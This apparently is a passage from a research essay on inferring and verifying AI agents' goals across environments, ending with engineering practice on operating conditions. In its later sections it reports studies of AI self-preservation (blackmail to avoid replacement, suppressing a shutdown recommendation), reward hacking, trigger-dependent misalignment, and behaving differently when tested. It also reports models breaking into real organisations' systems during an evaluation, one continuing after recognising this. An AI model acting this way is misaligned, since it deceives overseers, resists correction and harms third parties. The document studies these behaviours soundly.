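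The number of experiments is O(log(d/ε)), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. For a thousand states and an error of 0.01, the two tournaments take about ten rounds each and the gambles about seven, for a total of about 27 experiments. Doubling the number of states adds only two. The result is striking because researchers had considered the problem ill-posed, but it depends on powers that, as Amin and Singh admit, no real observer has.

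They then consider an observer who must choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. For each environment, their algorithm calculates how much of K an experiment there is guaranteed to eliminate, whatever the agent does, and it picks the environment with the largest guarantee. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with *n* experiments, this greedy method comes within ε of that reduction after at most *n* ln(V/ε) experiments, where *V* is now the volume of the set of candidates at the start.

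In Amin and Singh's simulations, one square of a ten-by-ten grid had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the observer saw behaviour in only one maze, its estimate for at least one square was wrong by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy method, the largest error was about 0.27. After 25 mazes drawn at random, it was about 0.97, which the greedy method had reached after 16, and the random methods seemed to have stopped improving. Amin and Singh suggest that the observer had by then learned whatever mazes of that sort typically reveal. A verifier might therefore be wary of relying on the number of test environments, since a hundred versions of the same office network may add little to the first few.

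Even trying every available environment may not be enough to identify the goal exactly. Walls can be placed on a grid of fixed size in only finitely many ways, so the observer can see only finitely many results. But the ratio of *y* to *x* can be any number, so some range of ratios will fit the results from every possible maze. The observer who can adjust the odds of a gamble doesn't have this problem.

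### When two environments are enough

Amin and Singh's agents never make mistakes. Cao and colleagues study agents that act partly at random but choose better actions more often, with a known parameter λ that controls the amount of randomness. This randomness lets an observer measure how much better one action is than another. If an agent that never makes mistakes always turns left, we learn only that left is at least as good as right. If a partly random agent turns left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, we learn that left is better by λ ln 9, or about 2.2λ.

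What we don't learn is whether left is better because of an immediate reward or because of where it leads. Cao and colleagues show that in a single environment this ambiguity is complete. Choose any value *v*(*s*) for each state, and there is exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and the sum runs over all the states *s′*. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 100 remain free.

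A second environment gives a second expression for the same rewards. In this example, setting the two expressions equal gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, a condition Cao and colleagues define precisely and call *value-distinguishing*, the rewards are determined except for a constant added to all of them. Changing the discount factor can be enough, even if the actions have the same effects.

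Cao and colleagues' definition is hard to check for a given pair of environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action *a*, then stacks these pairs into one large matrix. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, meaning its number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. The matrix had the required rank of 35 for all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. A pair of grids that differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray also passed the test.

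Passing the test in theory may not be enough, because an observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Rolland and colleagues point out that small errors in these estimates can change the rank, and Cao and colleagues note that if the equations are poorly conditioned, small errors become large errors in the rewards.

In one common situation, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather or customer demand, which changes over time without being affected by the agent or by anything else in the model. An agent might get extra reward on sunny days, but its behaviour wouldn't reveal this because it gets the extra reward whatever it does.

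A preference that has no effect on an agent's behaviour can still become harmful if the agent later gains influence over the variable it concerns. Suppose a trading system gets more reward when a share price is high, and during testing it trades too little to move the price. If the firm later gives it a hundred times as much money, it may be able to push the price up, and a preference that no test could have revealed would start to affect its behaviour.

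A verifier may not need the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues also find that observations in two environments are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an agent in the third would add no information about the reward. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid while exogenous wind blew it off course. The rewards couldn't be recovered because the wind was exogenous, but observing agents under four wind patterns provided enough information to train an optimal agent for a new pattern. Rolland and colleagues obtained a similar result with an economic model of a firm's investments. Observing the firm in two environments with slightly different random shocks to productivity did not identify its rewards, but was enough to predict its behaviour when the shocks were far larger.

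This is close to what a verifier needs to choose an environment class. The verifier could claim that any goal consistent with the tests leads to the same behaviour throughout the class, without claiming to know the goal. A computer can check this claim in Rolland and colleagues' models, but for an AI agent working on a company network, nobody has a list of all the states, let alone the matrices.

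### Moving to an environment nobody observed

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function inferred in one environment need not be even roughly right in a similar one, although the results so far might suggest that it would be. They allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, so the same action can earn different amounts depending on its outcome.

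Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor. When the agent tries to move right, it lands with equal probability on the square to the right, the one above that or the one below that. It slips in the same way when moving in other directions, and the grid wraps around at the edges. They describe two reward functions that agree about every action on this floor but are opposites on a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it intended. In the table below, R₁ and R₂ are a pair of this kind. R₃ and the sloping floor are additions to their example. On the sloping floor, moves to the right or left always end one square lower. A move to the left always earns the negative of the corresponding move to the right, and a move straight up or down earns nothing.

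| Reward function | Reward for landing right, up-right, down-right | Moving right on the slippery floor (average) | Moving right on the dry floor | Moving right on the sloping floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R₂ | −1, 2, 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| R₃ | 1, 3, −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An observer who sees the agent only on the slippery floor can't distinguish between the three. If the agent keeps moving right on the dry floor too, the observer can rule out R₂ but not R₃, which would make the agent turn round on the slope.

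Skalse and colleagues state the general result. For any true reward function, and any choice of average rewards for the states and actions where training and deployment differ, some reward function is equivalent to the true one in training and has those averages in deployment. Under any of the standard assumptions about how the agent chooses, data about its policy in training cannot rule this function out. Skalse and Abate measure how much two reward functions disagree in ranking all possible policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the dynamics differ in only one state, the reward functions that fit the training behaviour always include two at a distance of 1.

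Even a tiny difference between environments can change which action a system prefers, if the rewards are extreme enough. Suppose an action has two outcomes, which are equally likely in training but have probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent in deployment. Adding *D* to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting *D* from the reward for the second leaves the action's average reward in training unchanged, but raises it by 0.02*D* in deployment. To reverse a preference of size 1, *D* has to be more than 50. The more similar the environments are, the more extreme the hidden rewards must be. The theorems place no limit on *D*, so a verifier with independent reasons to think that a system doesn't care that much about any outcome would be in a better position than they imply.

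The same problem arises if the agent discounts the future differently. Suppose it can reach its destination directly or in two steps, and we add 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, they make the detour worth 10 more.

These results are consistent with those of Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues, who attach rewards to states and actions and assume that they are the same in each environment. But if an agent cares about how its actions turn out, the reward for an action is an average over the possible outcomes, and it changes when their probabilities change. A help-desk assistant that wants customers to be satisfied will value sending a standard reply more at a firm where such replies usually work. Skalse and Abate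 agree that their result about changed dynamics no longer applies if rewards depend only on the state and action, but they point out that an observer can use this restriction only if it is true of the agent. They also suggest that an observer may do better on average if the true reward function is probably simple. R₁ is the most natural of the three functions in the table, but a network's behaviour in training cannot show whether its goals are simple in the relevant sense.

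### The assumption of one fixed reward

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues it. An agent that never goes near the exit may dislike the exit, or it may want to leave and be bad at finding the way. Skalse and Abate show that methods that assume a perfectly optimal agent are not robust to any error in that assumption. Methods that assume a certain pattern of random mistakes can still identify the best policy when the pattern is wrong, as long as the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one. To recover the full ranking of policies, the observer must have the pattern right but can be wrong about the overall amount of randomness.

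The results about several environments also assume that the agent has the same reward function in all of them. If this assumption is false, sometimes no single reward function will fit the data. The observer would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the reward function had changed, the assumptions about the agent's mistakes were false, or the estimates of the transition probabilities were poor.

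At other times the failure would go unnoticed. Suppose a household robot chooses the kitchen over the hall in one building, and the hall over the study in another. An observer who assumes a fixed reward will conclude that the robot prefers the kitchen to the study. But if its preferences differ between the buildings, it may like the kitchen least of the three rooms in the second.

The observer could avoid this mistake by treating the kitchens in the two buildings as different states. A single reward function would then always cover both buildings, but the robot's behaviour in the first would no longer be evidence about the second. The methods in this section can combine evidence from several environments only because someone has decided which situations count as the same.

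That decision is harder to make if goals have wide content. The coin machine accepted the same coins in Panama as in the United States, so an observer would record the same policy in both countries and get the same set K. Describing the states in more detail doesn't help. Suppose the observer lists "drinks H2O" and "drinks XYZ" as separate states and offers Oscar a glass of each. He takes whichever is nearer, so the observer assigns them equal rewards, although on the externalist view he wants only one of them. Testing him in more environments would only add to the evidence that he treats the two liquids alike.

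## Do AI systems pursue different goals in different settings?

Researchers have moved trained systems into new settings and observed what changes, which tests something close to the assumption that an agent has the same goal everywhere. The results are hard to interpret because a system that behaves differently in a new setting may have a different goal there, or the same goal but different beliefs about its situation. For example, a person who takes the stairs during a fire alarm and the lift on other days wants to get downstairs both times.

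### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

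Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. An agent that ran into the first enemy would also miss the coin, but that would be a failure of capability. They consider such failures less dangerous because an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

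To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. In one, the agent is trying to maximise some reward function from a list of candidates. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a rule without any goal. Averaging over the candidates on each side gives the probabilities p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment although p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, one policy walked competently to where the goal used to be. For its path, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30, so the path was about e¹⁵·⁹, or 8 million, times more probable if the policy had a goal. For a policy that got stuck when it started from a new square, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. This method is a numerical form of interpretationism,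 but it requires a list of all the goals the system might have, and Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

The CoinRun agent's goal probably did not change when the coin moved. "Go right" explains what it did both before and after the move, while "get the coin" explains only what it did before. The training levels could not distinguish the two goals, the same ambiguity Amin and Singh found when inferring rewards from behaviour. The agent still collected many coins, but mostly because they were in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

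When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. This counts against the explanation that the agent wanted the coin and wrongly believed it was at the end, because an agent looking for the coin in its usual place would have stopped at the wall.

The same experiment shows why it can be risky to infer a system's goal from its internals. The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change it. A verifier who took the critic's estimates as the system's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop in front of the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and only the actor controls the agent.

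In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line was in the way, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This counts as misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, but the training mazes were consistent with both goals. In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, so it seems to have learned to value the keys themselves.

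More varied training levels help agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level found coins anywhere. The mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues put a piece of cheese somewhere in a region around one corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

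### Choosing training levels that expose the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why including a small share of unusual levels in training may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and do badly on the intended one. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Real training stops slightly short of the best possible average reward, by some amount ε. If α is no greater than ε, training can produce this agent.

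For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 200, a mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. A developer who accepts an average within 0.01 of the maximum could end up with this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in most deployment mazes, the mouse will do badly in most of them. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and its likelihood depends on which goals are easier to learn with the training method.

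Their remedy is to choose the training levels by *regret*, the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary gives it more mazes of that kind. An agent that can see which level it is in could, in principle, have no regret in any level. An agent that comes within ε of this ideal therefore has an expected regret of at most ε in deployment, however common each kind of level is there.

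This guarantee is environment-indexed, because it covers every mixture of levels from a specified set but no levels outside it. It is also a guarantee about performance, so an agent with low regret may still have some other goal that leads to the same behaviour in all of those levels. It assumes that developers can train the agent in the distinguishing levels and that the reward there is correct, which may be hardest to ensure in the unusual cases that matter.

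Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. The best version combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of each level's highest available reward. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

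For most real tasks nobody can calculate the highest available reward, so the adversary has to estimate it from the best score so far. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate made the level-editing method perform worse than ordinary training. High scores are rare when there are few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing. When there were no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some. A developer who uses this method still has to think of the kind of difference that might matter and make sure it can occur in training.

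### Language models after safety training

Developers train language models on many kinds of text and tasks, so a model can learn to behave differently in each. Most of the evidence concerns *misaligned* behaviour, which goes against what people want from the model. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned *reward hacking*, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, in a realistic version of the company's reinforcement learning. The models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scores.

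MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment disappeared on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some evaluations of agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions instead of just answering. A verifier who tested the models only in conversation would have missed this pattern, which MacDiarmid and colleagues called *context-dependent misalignment*.

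The models may have learned one goal for chats and another for agentic work, or they may have learned something about what people expected of them. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added a statement to the training prompts that reward hacking was allowed, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The statement changed what the hacking implied about the model's role, so the models' interpretation of their situation seems to have influenced what they learned.

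Dubiński and colleagues deliberately produced similar effects in smaller experiments. They built on the discovery of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that were harmless except for the fish recipes, which all contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking, such as how to make money quickly, and versions of the same questions that mentioned the sea or fishing. In other experiments, the cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string or a remark that the material was for a class.

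| Model and training data | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
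| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Python format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Educational purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The effect varies in strength. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time in the version with the educational cue, and 10,000 harmless chats removed most of the problem. Even on the worst of the three fish questions, "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", more than nine answers in ten were fine. Saying that the model has a malicious goal whenever someone mentions fishing would therefore be an exaggeration.

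Still, beliefs about the facts don't easily explain the difference. A fishing trip doesn't make harmful advice any more useful to the person who asked than a road trip does. We could say that the model has one goal throughout, to act as whatever sort of assistant the prompt seems to call for, and that the word "fishing" changes its estimate of which sort that is. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar when they speak of "conditional personas". But we can rewrite any list of goals for different contexts as a single goal with conditions attached, and the rewritten version doesn't let us predict what the next cue will do.

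Another of their experiments makes the single goal less plausible. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the trained models their name, using the same answer format as in training. Most rarely or never said "Hitler" without the system prompt, but nearly always did with it. Some also said it when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that used the prompt as information about which character to play should have become less likely to say "Hitler" in that case. A few familiar words seem to have been enough to trigger the behaviour, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

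On either interpretation, anyone making a claim about such a model's goals has to specify which prompts the claim covers. Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers who don't know what misaligned data the model was trained on are unlikely to guess the cues.

### Threats, conflicts and instructions

Training data are only one source of differences between settings. In Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, published in June 2025, Lynch and colleagues placed models in fictional companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when the company was about to replace them. By varying the conditions, they found that a threat to the model and a conflict between its goals and the company's both made misconduct more likely.

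Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, extended this approach at the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a message that recommended shutting the assistant down. They varied 12 features of these environments independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They call the conduct "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because a model may have innocent reasons for it.

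They measured each feature's effect on the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. In their statistical model,

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))),

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, the functions c₁ to c₁₂ give their effects, and *b* sets the starting rate for a particular model and environment. A feature that adds ln 2 to the sum doubles the odds. If the rate was 5 per cent, the odds were 1 to 19, and doubling them to 2 to 19 raises the rate to about 9.5 per cent. The same feature would raise a rate of 33 per cent to about 50 per cent. This lets the researchers compare the effect of a threat on a model that rarely misbehaves with its effect on one that often does.

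Giving the model a goal in its system prompt and putting its goals in conflict with those of the people around it had some of the largest effects on its behaviour. In 92 per cent of the cases where these two features had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour. Telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of also made a large difference, as did telling it to act independently or to consult people first. The operator can change all of these without changing the model's weights.

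A system prompt that states a goal may be the simplest way to give a model different goals in different settings. If one firm tells an assistant to put growth first and another tells the same assistant to put safety first, it seems natural to say the two installations have different goals. A verifier could instead say that both have the goal of doing what the operator wants, but this description has the same drawback as the earlier one about whoever holds the administrator account.

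The effect of conflicting goals is harder to interpret. In one environment, an employee asks an assistant to send an urgent email objecting to a decision about buying computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behavior. The three Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the employee for clarification when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and did not find the reasoning obviously misaligned, since a tense situation is a good reason to check before sending an email. A single goal of serving the employee well could explain both responses.

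One of the 12 features bears directly on whether the models were pursuing goals at all. The researchers varied whether the unsanctioned act would bring about the outcome that the model might want. An agent that suppresses a message to avoid being shut down has no reason to do so if the shutdown will go ahead anyway. This feature had only small effects, which Järviniemi and colleagues regard as some evidence that the models were responding more to the drama of the situation than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the clues about consequences were often subtle, and that they don't know whether the models noticed them. We would expect an agent that cares about consequences to behave the same way in both versions if it believed that the act would work in both.

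These figures don't measure how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. The first versions of the environments typically produced no cases, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. They tried the modifications on random combinations of features to keep comparisons between features fair.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that these experiments are tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported evaluation awareness in their 2026 models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that such reports are hard to compare because they use different measures.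 The paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

To study how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Lynch and colleagues asked a Claude model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. The model misbehaved more when it labelled the situation real than when it labelled it a test.

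The comparison doesn't establish that the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, because the researchers didn't control which runs the model took to be real. Something else about a run may have affected both what the model said and what it did. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict of goals made Claude 4.5 models more likely both to remark that they were in a test and to behave in unsanctioned ways.

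What a model writes is also an unreliable guide to what it has recognised. Heidari and colleagues measured the internal activity of six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They took 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and averaged the differences in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt. They used this average to score new prompts, half from real conversations and half from a test of honesty. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen real prompt scored as more like deployment than a randomly chosen test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

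At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the correlation between the internal score and what the model wrote was always below 0.19. When Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity towards the pattern associated with tests, some of the models mentioned tests more often, so the internal difference seems to have some influence on what they write. Part of the internal score may reflect differences in style between real conversations and benchmark questions. If these results carry over to larger models, a model may have recognised a test in many of the runs where it doesn't mention one.

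A better way to find out what evaluation awareness does is to change it and measure the effect on behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several such experiments, whose results differ. Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal activity connected with recognising tests and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. Schoen and colleagues added remarks about being in a test to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Evaluation awareness can therefore affect behaviour, but we can't assume that every model behaves better when it suspects a test.

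A model that behaves differently in different settings may still have the same goal in each. A model that wants to avoid causing harm could refuse to send a blackmail letter to a real person but write one in what it believes is a story. A model that wants to avoid retraining could behave well whenever it expects its developers to read the transcript. In both cases the goal stays constant and the model's beliefs about its situation change, but only the second model is deceiving its testers. The number of bad actions in each setting isn't enough to tell the two models apart, although which setting has more of them is a clue.

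A test can be a different environment for the system even if the tester has copied every user, tool and permission from the real one. In the notation used earlier, a tester who runs a copy *e*₁ hopes that the behaviour *d*(*e*₁) equals *d*(*e*₂), where *e*₂ is the real deployment. This is reasonable if the system can't tell the two apart, because it then receives the same inputs in both. If it can detect a difference, such as an unusually dramatic story or a company that doesn't exist, its behaviour can depend on that difference, and the test is evidence only about settings where the same cue is present. Researchers have shown that a model can learn such a rule by training one to add a certain kind of annotation to its code in tests but not elsewhere.

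### When the stated environment is not the actual one

A model may recognise a test, but it may also mistake a real environment for one. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that this had happened, days after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong. The company had asked its models to find a piece of secret information by breaking into computers in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner that ran the environment.

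Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. The models were carrying out the task in the prompt, and through most of each run they treated what they found as part of the exercise. If we describe the goal as capturing the secret in the exercise, it was the same in these runs as in all the others. The models' actions would have been harmless in the environment the prompt described, but they were acting on real systems.

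The three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and it carried on. The second reasoned that publishing what it had made would be wrong if it was on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The newest, an internal research model, concluded late in its run that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

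Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and attributes the behaviour mainly to false beliefs. This explanation fits the second and third models well, because the second had already identified the act as wrong if the setting was real, and the third stopped when its belief changed. It fits the first model less well. Anthropic says this model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but the detailed account reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have given more weight to completing the task than to whose computers it was using. Six runs without a controlled comparison can't show which explanation is right, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them.

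Believing they were in a test made these models behave worse, but the model in Lynch and colleagues' study misbehaved less when it said it was in one. A verifier therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a system look safer than it is.

The incidents also show that the environment stated in a claim needs to be checked. Anthropic and its partner could both have described the test setting as an isolated network, and only checking the connection would have shown that they were wrong. A claim about how the models behave on isolated networks could have been true and still not have applied to these six runs.

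## How do other industries tie safety claims to operating conditions?

The Anthropic incidents happened because the description of a test network was wrong. Engineers who build cars, rockets and construction machines face the same problem, because a safety claim that holds only under certain conditions is not much use unless somebody checks those conditions. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

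Engineers have several ways of attaching conditions to a claim, which differ mainly in who has to do the checking.

### Operational design domains

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions its developer designed it to drive in. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the term. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, explains how to write an operational design domain, mainly for vehicles that can drive themselves in some conditions but not all.

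The sample entry below is for an imaginary shuttle bus. The rain and speed limits are ISO's examples, and the rest is made up.

| Part of the domain | Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | All roads inside the town's ring road, except the harbour |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Less than 2.5 mm per hour |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but not horse riders |
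| Dynamic elements | The bus's own speed | Up to 70 km/h when it is dry, up to 40 km/h in rain |

A developer who names a general condition also claims everything that falls under it. If the entry said only "rainfall", it would include cloudbursts. Similarly, the zone includes every street inside the ring road that the developer hasn't excluded. The developer must also give an objective measurement for each attribute, so "light rain" would not be enough without the figure.

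Before deployment, the developer has to compare the domain with the conditions where the customer wants to use the vehicle. If the town has heavy rain every winter, the bus will meet conditions outside its domain and needs a safe way to deal with them, such as pulling over. ISO also recommends testing how the vehicle handles such conditions, for example by trying to switch on the automation in heavy rain to check that it stays off.

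ISO accepts that no practical list of operating conditions will cover everything that can happen in a real place. For example, a shuttle bus might meet a carnival float, which nobody thought to include or exclude.

### Safety elements out of context

The supplier of a component often doesn't know which vehicle it will end up in. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, therefore lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the rest of the vehicle and develops the component as if they were true. The component's safety claim then applies only if its user meets these "assumptions of use".

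The duty to check the assumptions of use passes to the integrator, the company that builds the component into a vehicle. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip manufacturer Microchip's safety documentation, states that the integrator "shall" verify and fulfil all of these assumptions, and defines "shall" as binding. The supplier usually lists them in a safety manual. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, this manual describes the constraints on using the component and the work needed to integrate it.

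Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe one such component, used in two machines, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The component is software that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a recorded position. One safety requirement is that the arm stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of that position. The developers can promise this only if the sensor that measures the arm's angle is accurate to 0.02 radians, the mechanism that moves the arm is accurate to 0.01, and the recorded position adds no error. The software's commands are accurate to 0.01 radians, so the largest allowed errors add up to exactly 0.04.

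A small wheel loader, which often works outside construction sites, meets these conditions because it has a better sensor and a code that detects errors in the stored position. A very large one doesn't, because nobody has ensured that its arm moves accurately enough. The integrator can still use the software on the large loader. That machine works on closed sites and its tasks don't need much precision, so stopping in slightly the wrong place affects quality but not safety.

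Other conditions apply to every machine. The software switches itself off above a certain driving speed, which the integrator must set at 20 km/h or lower. This speed is 20 km/h on the large loader and 10 km/h on the small one.

McDermid and colleagues find this approach difficult in practice because a component's uses can vary so much. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Analysing every arrangement is more complex than analysing the one a manufacturer has chosen.

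### Assume-guarantee contracts

The conditions on the lifting arm are an example of an assume-guarantee contract. This is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's environment and G is a guarantee about its behaviour. A component *M* satisfies the contract if, for every environment *E*,

if *E* satisfies A, then *M* running in *E* satisfies G.

If *E* doesn't satisfy A, the component may do anything without breaking the contract. Bertrand Meyer developed a version of this idea for programming, called design by contract. In Artima's *Failure, Preconditions, and Reuse*, an interviewer quotes Meyer's rule that code is not bound by its guarantee when its assumption is false, and infers that the code may then return a wrong result.

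A more demanding assumption therefore makes a contract easier to satisfy. If no possible environment satisfies A, every component satisfies the contract, including a broken one. So the integrator needs to check both that A is true of the machine and that the supplier has proved that G follows from A.

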